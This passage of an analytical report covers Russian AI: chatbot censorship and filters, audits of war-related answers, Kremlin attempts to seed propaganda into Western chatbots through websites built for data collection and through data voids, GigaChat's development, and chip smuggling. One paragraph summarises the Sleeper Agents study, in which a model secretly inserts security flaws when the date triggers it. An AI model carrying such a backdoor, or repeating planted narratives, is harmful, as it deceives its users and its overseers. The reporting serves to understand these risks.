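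A likely explanation in the case of Russian is that Russian law punishes public opposition to the war, so Russian-language web pages on the subject lean heavily towards the state's view, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) points out. The Latvian company Tilde, which developed that model, filters Russian state propaganda out of its training data for this reason, but most developers don't. An American chatbot may therefore give Russian speakers a view of the war closer to the Russian state's than it gives English speakers, which is the opposite of what officials fear.

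### What Russian chatbots will not discuss

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, used the Ghent University team's collection of descriptions to study censorship. They selected 156,486 answers in which 14 of the larger models described 2,371 politicians, soldiers, diplomats and activists. They counted outright refusals and omissions, where a model left out a crime or an achievement that at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned.

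Only 3.3 per cent of answers were refusals, but GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian. They also refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others, and Gemini, with its standard safety filters on, refused most about people from the United States and other rich countries. Several developers seem to be most nervous about politics at home, but only the Russian models clearly refused most in their own main language.

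The evidence on omissions is weaker. YandexGPT left out a lot, but so did Claude, and both tend to give short answers. Most of the models used as the standard were Western, so the method may exaggerate omissions by the others. Some refusals may also occur because a model has no information about a minor politician.

In January 2025 Meduza and another independent outlet, Holod, asked DeepSeek, GigaChat and YandexGPT politically sensitive questions in Russian. Meduza's *‘Certain topics are temporarily restricted’* (2025) calls the exercise "by no means scientific". GigaChat returned a stock notice about restricted topics when asked how Alexey Navalny died, what kind of regime Russia has and what happened on 24 February 2022. YandexGPT responded to the Navalny question by suggesting a web search. DeepSeek answered, and described Russia's regime as authoritarian or hybrid. The following month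 Alice told an American news outlet that it had "better keep quiet" about Putin, according to Straight Arrow's *‘Alice,’ Russia’s AI, says ‘better keep quiet’ on Putin, political questions*.

Yandex has drawn criticism even when its chatbot, Alice, avoids answering. In May 2024 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of the Security Council, called Alice a "terrible coward" for dodging questions about Ukraine and about American laws on seizing Russian assets (The Moscow Times, 2024). The Bell covered his attack under the headline "Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot."

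Later that month the head of the presidential human rights council complained that Alice and Marusia, an assistant from the internet company VK, would not say who the Donbas belonged to. Alexander Krainov of Yandex replied that avoiding the question was the best the company could do, because a bad answer would probably get the assistants banned. Igor Ashmanov, a council member, objected that a child "should have one answer", according to *The head of the Human Rights Council criticized "Alice" and "Marusya"* (2024), a repost of Russian press coverage. Krainov's reply suggests that Yandex was trying to stay out of trouble, not to teach Alice any values.

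### Who started the war?

The differences are easiest to see when chatbots are asked who started the war in Ukraine. Holod asked this in January 2025. A year later Ihor Samokhodskyi, the Ukrainian founder of the research project Policy Genome, published a larger audit. He asked six chatbots seven questions about the war in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and two evaluators scored the 126 answers, according to the Lithuanian outlet Respublica. The table combines Holod's results with those in Samokhodskyi's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (2026) and his newspaper article *I tested Russia's AI*. The exact wording of the question varied.

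| Chatbot | Language and date | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Russian, January 2025 | Most countries hold Russia responsible; Russia blames threats from Ukraine and NATO |
| YandexGPT | Russian, January 2025 | No answer; suggests a web search |
| Alice | Russian, January 2026 | Ukraine started it, with Western backing |
| DeepSeek | English and Ukrainian, January 2026 | Russia is the aggressor |
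| One Western chatbot | January 2026 | It "depends on one's perspective" |

When asked seven questions in Russian, Alice endorsed the Kremlin's version in six answers and refused none. In English, it refused to answer six. Euronews (2026) reported that it often refused in Ukrainian too. DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but used Kremlin terms such as "special military operation" in two of its seven Russian answers. The Western chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) were right 86 to 95 per cent of the time and never endorsed propaganda outright.

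With seven questions in each language, a single answer moves a score by 14 percentage points. *Stochastic lies*, an earlier audit of Perplexity, Bard and Bing Chat, found that chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days. Samokhodskyi is also campaigning for Western governments to respond to Russian AI. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain why a chatbot refuses almost every question in English and none in Russian.

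YandexGPT avoided the question in January 2025, and a year later Alice was answering it with the official version. Officials had demanded one answer and seem to have got it. But nobody has documented a decision at Yandex to comply, and Holod and Samokhodskyi may not have tested the same product.

### Filters and training

A company can keep a chatbot away from a subject by adding a separate filter that checks questions and answers and substitutes a stock text. It can also train the model itself to respond differently. Anyone who runs the model without the filter avoids the stock text but still gets the trained responses.

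Most of the Russian refusals seem to come from filters. Noels and colleagues found that GigaChat and YandexGPT gave identical refusals to many different questions, which is unlikely when a model writes each answer from scratch. Meduza showed that GigaChat's filter was shallow. The chatbot would not discuss what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. But when Meduza asked about a photograph of a man facing tanks there, it described how the Chinese army had killed civilians, then refused to say how many.

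Samokhodskyi recorded something similar with Alice. The chatbot wrote that Russian forces were responsible for the killings in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, and seconds later replaced the answer with a refusal. He concludes that Alice "knows the truth" and that Yandex programmed the chatbot to hide it. A more cautious reading is that the model learned the accurate account in training and a second program removed the answer after the model wrote it.

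GigaChat's answers have also changed too quickly for retraining to explain. In August 2025 it was recommending bloggers whom the state had declared "foreign agents", including Navalny. According to Meduza, it stopped one day after The Bell reported this. Its developer could have blocked a list of names in that time.

Sber later released GigaChat 3 as an open-weight model, so outsiders can run it without the bank's filters. A user of the forum LessWrong, iva, asked it 21 sensitive questions in English and Russian. It refused two in English and three in Russian. It gave three pro-Russian answers, all in Russian, as did OpenAI's GPT-4o. Qwen, on questions about China, took the Chinese government's side in 19 of 21 answers in each language tested. This was a quick test, and another chatbot both wrote the questions and judged the answers, but it suggests that Sber had put very little official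 doctrine into the model itself.

Sber's image generator, Kandinsky, has a crude filter. *Generic visuality of war?* (2025) found that it blocked 49 per cent of prompts about the war, including some about Russia's "liberation" of Ukrainian cities, the Kremlin's own word. It also refused any prompt that contained the word "Ukraine". The filter probably serves to keep Sber out of the news rather than to promote the official view, since it blocks some prompts that use the Kremlin's wording. Two years earlier, a member of parliament had complained to prosecutors about Ukrainian flags in Kandinsky's images.

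Alice's Russian answers do not fit this pattern, because a filter that only blocks text cannot write an argument that Ukraine started the war. Respublica reports that Alice's argument included a "coup d'état in 2014". Yandex may have trained the model to answer this way or given it hidden instructions, or Alice may have summarised Russian web pages that it found while answering. Outsiders cannot tell which. In the last case, Alice would be passing on Russian censorship of the web without any extra effort from Yandex.

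### Russian stories in foreign chatbots

Officials worry about foreign values in Russian homes, but people in Russia have also been trying to get Russian narratives into foreign chatbots. The best-known effort is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. Few people read the sites, so researchers suspect they are meant for the software that collects text for AI models. Some call this "AI grooming". According to UTS (2025), a Sydney university, Australia's public broadcaster reported in May 2025 that a Pravda site was part of an attempt to "poison" chatbots before the federal election.

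In March 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It worded its questions in three ways, from innocent to openly malicious, and reported that 33 per cent of the answers repeated the false claim. Those chatbots have since been replaced, but in November 2026 the Czech bloggers Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka (2026), in *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence*, still used the figure to argue that models repeat Kremlin falsehoods more and more often.

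Later in 2025, another team tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 and got a much lower figure. About 5 per cent of the answers repeated a false claim, and about 8 per cent referred to a Kremlin-linked site, usually with a warning. The researchers attributed most of these references to "data voids", subjects on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing. If a Pravda site has the only page about an invented scandal in a small Ukrainian town, a chatbot that searches the web will find that page, whether or not anyone wrote it for chatbots.

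Other audits support this explanation. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 300 prompts about the war in five languages. Eighteen per cent of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. Odessa Journal reported that the share was just over 10 per cent for neutral questions and about 25 per cent for manipulative ones, and that data voids made such citations more likely. A chatbot can cite a source to rebut it, so these figures are not comparable with NewsGuard's. The Global Disinformation Index deliberately looked for data voids. In its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of 128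 answers.

That last figure is alarming only for people who ask about such obscure subjects. Greene and Shapiro (2026) thought earlier audits had asked too few questions, so for *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* they built an automated system to ask many more. They found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than those audits suggested, and least when asked general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time, but in many cases they did not.

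The evidence favours data voids over mass poisoning, but a propagandist can create a void by inventing a story that nobody else has covered. Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under American sanctions, describe a plan for fake websites and copies of Wikipedia that would feed Russian narratives to search engines and chatbots. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia creates fake Wikipedia-style sites to influence AI and users* (2026) summarises the documents, which Bloomberg obtained. They are good evidence of what the company intended but poor evidence that the plan worked, since contractors have an incentive to overpromise to clients.

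### What happens when models read state media

Russia's ordinary state media also appear openly in the training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, October 2026) released WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages, extracted from FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models. Russian state media account for 8.3 million of the English pages, second only to the United States, and 6.2 million of the pages in other languages, more than any other country.

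State media make up well under 1 per cent of FineWeb's English pages and about 1 per cent of its Russian ones, but they can dominate a subject. A case study of the war used 215,984 English-language articles from Russian state outlets and only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian outlets typically wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia annexed it.

Among English state-media pages, the share from outlets whose governments control the content rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The team attributes the latest jump to publishers blocking the software that collects web pages, since the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold. Broadcasters that blocked it to protect their work from AI companies thereby increased the share of pages from outlets such as RT.

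The team then tested what happens when a chatbot looks up state media before it answers. They asked four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories and counted an answer as accurate if it agreed with Wikipedia. Using state media lowered accuracy in 8 of 16 settings, raised it in 2 and made little difference in the other 6. Using Wikipedia raised accuracy in 7 of 8 settings, as one would expect, since accuracy was measured against Wikipedia. English-language state media, which governments aim at foreigners, did the most to make a model's answers differ between languages.

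These results may overstate the danger in daily use. The four models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and the researchers gave them only state media to read. A chatbot that searches the open web will usually also find independent reporting, except in a data void.

### Whether the answers change anyone's mind

Researchers know far more about what chatbots write than about how it affects readers. Samokhodskyi cites an experiment by Britain's AI Security Institute, published in *Science*, with nearly 77,000 participants. It found that conversations with chatbots can shift political opinions, and that more than a third of the effect remained a month later. This is stronger evidence of a lasting effect than the co-writing experiment provided.

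But the researchers had told the chatbots to persuade people, and the participants were British. Someone who asks Alice about Bucha gets a short answer rather than a sustained attempt to persuade them. Samokhodskyi also writes that chatbots are especially persuasive when they use inaccurate information. The experiment showed only that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and the false claims themselves may not have persuaded anyone.

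In Russia, Alice repeats the account of the war that television has given since 2022, so it may change few minds. Alice's and GigaChat's refusals to answer could matter more if they discourage people who had begun to ask questions. No published experiment seems to have tested either effect on Russians or measured how foreign chatbots affect their values. Putin's warning that foreign models are reshaping millions of minds is therefore still a guess, as is Samokhodskyi's description of Alice as an "information weapon".

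## How independent are Russia's own models?

Russia has at least one large language model that nobody abroad could switch off. Sber released GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026, and its engineers appear to have trained it from scratch. But the model's instructions are written for American chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to Russia, and on several tests it is a year or more behind the best foreign models. Other Russian companies, including Yandex, have built models on top of Chinese or American ones.

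### What a foreign supplier can switch off

Putin's warning about a button that stops everything has a factual basis. In March 2022 Microsoft, Oracle and SAP stopped new sales in Russia, and two years later Microsoft began cutting Russian companies off from its cloud services. In July 2025 Microsoft briefly locked Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, out of its email. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in Russia.

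In December 2024, Putin told the AI Journey conference that "we must create such technologies ourselves" and that Russia should do so with anyone willing to work with it, according to the speech published on the President of Russia site. TASS's *Russia needs sovereign AI technologies* reports that he gave another reason in January 2026, which was that Russia needed its own language models to develop autonomous systems, a category that includes military drones.

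But a button only works on a service that the supplier runs on its own computers, not on a model that a Russian company has already copied. It probably does not work on chips either. Chinese regulators asked Nvidia about this in July 2025, and the company replied that its chips have no kill switch. The slower danger is that a supplier refuses to sell the next batch. So it helps to ask, for each thing a model needs, whether Russia already has it or must keep buying it:

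| Need | Where Russia gets it | What foreigners could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Abroad, often through intermediaries | Block new supplies |
| Data centres | Builds its own, partly with imported equipment | Delay construction |
| Electricity | Its own power stations | Very little |
| Training data | Mostly the worldwide web | Block future copying |
| Methods and code | Largely published American and Chinese work | Keep new work secret |
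| Staff | Its own universities | Hire them |
| Users | Mostly at home | Offer them something better |

Chips are the weakest point. Staff come second, because a country can lose them without anyone imposing a sanction.

### Did Sber train GigaChat itself?

Sber has released three generations of its flagship in about a year:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
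| GigaChat 3 Ultra, preview | November 2025 | 702 billion | 36 billion |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 billion | 28 billion |
| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 708 billion | 41 billion |

The last column is much smaller because all three are "mixture of experts" models. Most of their parameters belong to blocks called experts, and the model uses only a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word). This makes a very large model much cheaper to run. GigaChat 4 selects eight of 256 experts and adds one that it always uses, as Antipov reported in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (2026).

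*Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (CNews, 2026), which relays information from Sber, reports that GigaChat 4 can plan a task, use outside tools, check the result and correct its mistakes, working for several hours without help. It adds that leading foreign models could already work this way. The model is therefore a Russian example of the agents that Putin described on the same day.

Doubts about GigaChat's origins go back to GigaChat 3, which closely resembled DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024 with 671 billion parameters. Sber acknowledged the resemblance in its description, *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (702B-A36B)*, which called the model "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but "trained from scratch on our own corpus". The page for the next version, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, referred users to DeepSeek's instructions for help setting it up.

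Sber's account is believable. The two models differ in size, and engineers cannot simply copy parameters between models with different dimensions. For version 3.5, Sber moved further from DeepSeek's design and published the base model along with a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Outsiders can use these to trace how the model's abilities developed. The earliest checkpoints of a model trained from scratch should show very little knowledge, while an adapted model would be fluent from the start. How conclusive this test is depends on how early the published checkpoints begin.

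The methods, however, come partly from abroad. According to Faisal (2026), in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*, GigaChat 4 has 48 layers that use Gated DeltaNet and 16 that use DeepSeek's "sparse attention". Researchers at MIT and Nvidia devised Gated DeltaNet. Both methods help a model handle very long texts without reprocessing everything at each step. Such borrowing is normal (DeepSeek's own models are based on a design that Google researchers published in 2017), and nobody can withdraw a method once it is published.

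Sber trained GigaChat mainly on web pages, program code, electronic documents and mathematical problems. The web now contains a lot of text written by foreign chatbots, so GigaChat has almost certainly learned something from them. Still, Sber controls every step from the raw text onwards, and GigaChat should qualify fairly easily as a sovereign model under the July law.

Training from scratch also has a practical advantage for Russian, because Sber's engineers could build their own tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer designed mainly for English breaks Russian words into more pieces. Since a model does a fixed amount of computation per token, the same sentence takes more computation in Russian.

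### Yandex and T-Bank

Yandex released YandexGPT 5 Pro in February 2025. Its engineers disclosed that they had started from the parameters of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and continued training on their own data. Yandex can also train a model from scratch, as it did with YandexGPT 5 Lite, a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters. It published the parameters of Lite but not those of Pro.

Less is known about Alice AI, which replaced YandexGPT as Yandex's main brand in October 2025. Yandex did not publish the main model's parameters at launch, so outsiders could not compare them with Qwen's. The following month, NEI Magazine reported, the company showed Alice AI to Putin at AI Journey. Shortly afterwards, he demanded that Russian specialists train and control the country's models at every stage, a standard YandexGPT 5 Pro would not have met.

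The models of T-Bank, a large online bank, would not either. In *GigaChat*, a page on a Russian code-sharing site, Sber's developers labelled their rival's T-lite as "llama 3.1 8B based", meaning that T-Bank had adapted a model from the American company Meta. T-Bank later used Qwen. In December 2024 Putin praised T-Bank, alongside MTS and VK, for "great strides" in developing neural models.

### A year behind, or more

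Sber compared GigaChat 4 with several foreign open-weight models. The table adds two results that Anthropic, an American developer, reported for its own models.

| Test | GigaChat 4 | Others |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software errors) | 80.9% | Claude Opus 4.5: 80.9% (November 2025) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (carrying out tasks on a command line) | 71.3% | DeepSeek 4.1: 61.8%; GLM-5.3: 71.7%; Mistral Large 4: 77.8% |
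| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 35.4% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 74.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 23.9% | DeepSeek 4.1: 43.4%; Claude Fable 5.2: 74.2%, with tools (November 2026) |

On the first test, GigaChat 4 matched a leading American model's score almost exactly a year later. It is further behind on the last test, where OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 25 per cent without tools in August 2025. On the command-line test, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is level with GigaChat 4, and the French Mistral is ahead of it.

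The gap between the two programming tests is the most revealing result. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified have been public for years, and developers can train their models on similar ones. DeepSWE uses longer tasks, and there GigaChat 4 gets less than half the score of a model from DeepSeek's cheaper "Flash" line. Sber was also selective about the rivals it included in its comparison. Faisal points out that it left out Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, two of the strongest Chinese open models. Informpskov.ru, a news agency in the Pskov region, said in *Сбер представил GigaChat 4* (2026) that GigaChat 4 was among the best open models in the world, which is defensible on some tests.

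Progress has been fast, though. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra fixed 8.6 per cent of the errors in SWE-bench Verified, and version 3.5 fixed 42.6 per cent, according to Sber's page *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*. Antipov gives 64.7 per cent for the same model. The scores probably differ because the model worked through different software, or because one score is for a version that reasons at length before answering, so even two scores from one company are hard to compare.

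In July GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averaged 60.1 across 15 tests, roughly matching the 61.0 of DeepSeek's V3.2, a Chinese model that was more than half a year old. Sber released the model's reasoning version in September. Dexter's *Российский ответ на DeepSeek R1 и OpenAI o4-mini* (2026), on the technology site iXBT, presented it as a Russian answer to DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which came out in January and April 2025.

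A one-year lag matters less for some purposes than others. A model at the level of late 2025 can draft letters, summarise files and write a good deal of code. It is poorly suited to frontier research or to finding weaknesses in an opponent's software, because the side with the better model has the advantage in those tasks.

### Chips through the back door

Russia cannot make chips for training large models. Its main manufacturer, Mikron, makes circuits of 65 nanometres and larger, while Nvidia's H100 needs a process of about 4 nanometres. In May 2024 the industry ministry announced Russia's first home-built lithography machine, which prints circuits on silicon. It worked at 350 nanometres, a level that leading manufacturers reached in the mid-1990s. Russian companies designed more modern processors, Baikal and Elbrus, but the Taiwanese company TSMC made them, and it stopped after the invasion.

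Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, but its chips still get there. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia between April and August of that year, for about 300 million dollars. Each server holds eight high-end chips made by Nvidia or its competitor AMD, so this one channel supplied roughly 8,900 chips.

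If Sber's engineers were as efficient as DeepSeek's, they could have trained GigaChat 4 in three months on about 2,000 chips of the class DeepSeek used for V3. Sber planned to train the model on 20 trillion tokens, and it uses 41 billion parameters for each. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per token for every parameter in use, which makes about 5 × 10²⁴ calculations in total. That is one and a half times what DeepSeek needed for V3, whose main training run took less than two months on 2,048 chips.

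The servers from India would therefore have been more than enough for a model of this size, though nobody has shown publicly who ended up with them. Russia trained a large model despite sanctions, but they still limit what it can attempt. Meta used nearly eight times as much computation for Llama 3.1 in 2024, and that autumn Elon Musk's company xAI was running a single cluster of 100,000 H100s. A developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. In *GigaChat Family* (2025), Sber's own researchers blamed the shortage of Russian foundation models mainly on the computing resources they require.

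Official figures capture almost none of this. The 2024 strategy put Russia's supercomputer capacity at 0.073 exaflops in 2022. That is almost exactly the combined score of the seven Russian machines then on the TOP500, a public list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and Yandex owned about two-thirds of that capacity. Russian organisations have since had good reason not to advertise new machines. Microsoft's Eagle supercomputer reached 0.56 exaflops on the same test with 14,400 H100s. At that rate, the chips from India alone would score about 0.35 exaflops, nearly five times Russia's official total. Smuggled chips could therefore have brought the government much closer to its target of one exaflop than the public list suggests.

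Money is a smaller obstacle than supply, at least for a single model. The business newspaper Vedomosti reported that experts put the cost of developing Sber's new flagship at 4 to 6 billion roubles, or about 50 to 75 million dollars. That is roughly a sixth to a quarter of what the federal AI project received from the state over four years. But the American companies Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested well over 300 billion dollars in 2025, much of it in data centres.

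Huawei's Ascend chips are the obvious alternative to Nvidia's, but Chinese companies want more of them than Huawei can make. Buying from China would also leave Russia dependent on foreign suppliers, who could refuse to sell.

### Reactors for data centres

Electricity is Russia's strongest advantage in AI, and Putin often cites it. In November 2025 he said Russia would build 38 nuclear power units in less than two decades, mainly in the Urals, Siberia and the Far East, with almost as much capacity as all its present plants. He also promised mass production of small nuclear plants, floating and on land, which could be placed near the users of a data centre. Russia is "perhaps the only country in the world" already producing and using such plants, he said, according to NEI Magazine. He mentioned coal from Kuzbass and large hydroelectric stations as well.

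Some of this exists. Rosatom's floating plant, the Akademik Lomonosov, has supplied the Arctic port of Pevek since 2019 and can generate 70 megawatts. Rosatom also has a data centre next to its Kalinin nuclear plant, north-west of Moscow, with a planned capacity of 48 megawatts. Russia has far more electricity than chips to use it. The 1,111 servers from India would draw perhaps 15 megawatts, including cooling, and a single floating plant could power four or five times as many.

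Power is scarce in some regions, however. Since January 2025 the government has banned cryptocurrency mining in several of them, in some cases only during the winter, because local grids could not meet demand. Most commercial data centres are around Moscow, far from the planned Siberian reactors. Distance does not matter for training a model, which can take months, but Putin is right that it matters for services that must respond in fractions of a second. Timing is also a problem, because a large reactor usually takes seven years or more to build, while the chips in a data centre are out of date after three or four.

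In November 2026 Putin called for a system of public-private partnership to build data centres quickly, Kommersant reported. That month the energy ministry proposed a "take or pay" rule for data centres from 2027, according to a headline in Vedomosti. Under such a rule, customers pay for all the power they reserve, even if they do not use it. Officials probably proposed it because they expect some developers to reserve more than they can use, which is likely when chips are hard to get.

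### The engineers who left

In December 2022 Maksut Shadayev, the digital minister, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the industry's workforce, had left Russia that year and not returned. He added that 80 per cent of them still worked for Russian companies from abroad. The first figure is more credible than the second, because a minister has no reason to exaggerate how many people left and some reason to play down the effects.

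Johannes Wachs reached a similar estimate by another method in *Digital traces of brain drain* (2023). He looked at software developers who had listed a Russian location on GitHub, a site for sharing code. By November 2022, 11.1 per cent of them had changed it to another country, compared with 2.8 per cent of developers in nearby countries that were not involved in the war. Those who left had been more active and had worked with more people than those who stayed, so a head count understates the loss.

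Russian AI's largest single loss came in 2024, when Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business but kept about 1,300 employees, mostly engineers, and a data centre in Finland. The parent renamed itself Nebius, and Nvidia invested in it that December. People who had built Yandex's computing systems now rent out the newest Nvidia chips from Amsterdam, chips that their former colleagues cannot legally buy.

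None of these figures counts AI specialists separately, and building a large model does not take many. DeepSeek's report on V3 lists about 200 contributors. Sber has evidently kept a capable team, or it could not have improved GigaChat so quickly. The shortage will probably hurt the ordinary companies that are supposed to adopt AI more. *The Kremlin* (2026), from the Indian think tank Gateway House, counts only 38 Russian AI companies and notes that the state keeps funding start-ups despite the brain drain.

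### Thirty-first of eighty-three

In 2024 Tortoise Media, a British news company, put Russia 31st of 83 countries in its *Global AI Index*, behind India and Brazil. The index combines 122 measures of investment, innovation and use. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* lists 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China, three from France and none from Russia.

Russian officials complain that such rankings are not objective, and they have a point about the data. Stanford takes its figures on talent largely from LinkedIn, which Russia blocked in 2016. It measures private investment by the money that start-ups raise, so it misses Sber's internal spending. No index counts smuggled chips. GigaChat 3 and its successors also came out after both publications.

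Other errors make Russia look stronger than it is. Tortoise gives countries credit for having a government AI strategy, whether or not it produces results. Sber also accounts for so much of Russian AI that a national average obscures how little AI work happens outside a few companies. Russia's rank of thirty-first is probably too low for its ability to train a large model, which very few countries have shown they can do, but may be about right for everything else.

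### A choice on every phone

Developers also need users, who pay for a model and whose complaints help improve it. In his latest speech Putin proposed a "choice window" for every mobile operating system in use in Russia. He said citizens could choose "which AI model, including a domestic one" to use, instead of being given a single preset system, according to Prime's *Путин на AI Journey* (2026). Vesti and Kommersant also reported the proposal, without saying who would draw up the list.

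Russia has successfully used regulation to help a domestic product before. In 2017 Google settled a case with the Russian competition authority by agreeing to let owners of Android phones choose their search engine. Yandex's share of searches on those phones rose from under 40 per cent to about half within two years, as some people who had kept Google because it was the default switched to Yandex.

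A window for AI models would be harder to arrange. Google still had a large business in Russia in 2017, whereas Apple stopped selling there in 2022 and has little business there to lose. The choice might also be limited to Russian models and perhaps a few Chinese ones, since the leading American developers do not serve Russia. Even so, this is the most liberal of the measures meant to help Russian models, because it would let them win users from foreign ones without banning anything.

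### Adapt a foreign model or start from scratch?

Companies such as T-Bank have a good economic reason to adapt Chinese models. Alibaba and DeepSeek have already paid for the most expensive stage of training and give the resulting models away. A Russian company can then use its few chips to tailor a model to its customers' needs.

Early results did not favour starting from scratch either. Sber's developers tested their small GigaChat-20B, from 2024, on a Russian version of a standard knowledge test, and it scored 58.4 per cent. T-Bank's adapted Llama scored 55.5, only slightly more than the original's 54.1. Google's Gemma, which no Russian company had modified, scored highest at 62.6. GigaChat took the least computing power to run of the four, since it used only 3 billion parameters at a time.

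Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chief executive, argues the opposite. He told Reuters in November 2025 that countries with their own language models were forming a new "nuclear club", and that Russia needed two or three original models, not retrained foreign ones, for sensitive uses such as health care and public services. Sber sells such a model, so he has a commercial interest in saying this, but two good arguments support him.

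One danger is hidden behaviour, which Putin had in mind when he spoke of outsiders covertly using a program in their own interests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the year in its instructions was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training. A Russian company that retrained a foreign model could not be sure it had removed such behaviour. Nobody is publicly known to have found any that was deliberately planted in a Chinese open-weight model, so the danger justifies care in power stations and ministries but is only a weak reason to avoid Qwen in a call centre.

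A downloaded model can be used indefinitely, but it becomes outdated, and replacing it depends on a foreign company's willingness to release a newer one for free. In September 2025 Alibaba kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed. If Chinese developers did the same with all their new models, Russian companies that only knew how to adapt them would fall further behind each year. "Dependence renamed" is a fair description of a national plan that relies on the next free release, though it is too harsh for a model already on a Russian server.

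Training a model from scratch, however, increases Russia's dependence on foreign chips, because it takes far more computing power than adapting an existing model and Russia cannot make the chips itself. A country under a chip embargo could reasonably adapt foreign models for most purposes and keep one or two teams that can train their own, in case free models stop being available. Russia has ended up with roughly this arrangement, and the July law allows for it by separating "sovereign" and "national" models into different classes.

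Sber's terms make foreign models more attractive than officials might like. Anyone may use GigaChat 4 commercially, but Antipov reports that the suggested set-up needs 16 H100s, more than most Russian firms could obtain. The smaller version, with 37 billion parameters, runs on one H100, but its licence allows free use only by individuals for non-commercial purposes, so a business would need an agreement with Sber. Alibaba has released Qwen models of about that size that any business can use for free.

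## How do officials speak of AI in war?

Putin sets his strictest standard of independence for defence, where a supplier's refusal could lead to deaths as well as financial losses. He mentions military AI often but briefly, usually in opening remarks before a meeting continues behind closed doors. His defence minister, Andrei Belousov, gives more detail and describes more modest technology, programs that help a weapon recognise a target and navigate.

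### An advantage for whoever is first

In 2017 Putin told schoolchildren that drones would fight the wars of the future. In April 2025 he told officials in charge of arms production that the troops had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, including about 4,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones a day, and still needed more, according to the Kremlin's transcript (President of Russia, *Meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission*, 2025). A pilot wearing goggles steers an FPV drone using video from its camera, so people were flying most of the drones he described.

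He discussed AI separately, as part of the "automated battle command systems" that he wanted industry to produce faster. New satellites would supply reconnaissance and secure communications, and commanders would see the battle in real time. He joked that AI had become fashionable, "discussed at all meetings in all spheres without exception", then said that whoever used it first in the military sphere would have "huge advantages on the battlefield". That is close to his 2017 maxim. It is also compatible with his November 2026 revision, which was about owning the newest AI rather than using it first, but he still talks about AI in war as though there is a race to win.

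AI was the first item at a Security Council session in late December 2025, where Putin turned to Belousov to discuss "additional measures" for defence, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Discussed AI Development Measures with Security Council* (2025). TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* reported that the state armaments programme for 2027 to 2036 also provides for wide use of AI. The programme's list of spending priorities begins with strategic nuclear forces, but this does not show that anyone plans to let AI control nuclear weapons.

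The American and Israeli attack on Iran, which started on 28 February 2026, may have made AI a more urgent subject for Putin. American forces reportedly used AI to pick out many of their targets. Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin, as Kremlin moves to dismantle the last pieces* (2026) suggests that he began to talk actively about AI because the attack had impressed and frightened him. The dates do not fit, because the Security Council session took place two months before the attack.

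Recently he has also mentioned the dangers. At AI Journey in November 2026 he said that AI could become an even more powerful *orudie* in human hands, both for creating things and for doing harm, "including in the military sphere", RT reported. *Orudie* usually means a tool, but it can also mean an artillery piece. He said that the growing autonomy of AI systems and the spread of AI agents increase the risk, according to the Moscow news site m24.ru. He did not propose limiting either in Russia's weapons.

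### The Kremlin meeting of 10 April 2026

Leading Russian technology companies and government officials attended the April meeting, Business Magazine reported. The meeting was about AI across the economy, but Putin kept returning to defence. He said that Russia's sovereignty and existence depended on keeping pace with change, and that the country "must possess the most advanced technologies and rely on fully sovereign domestic products", according to RT's *Putin orders major AI project* (2026).

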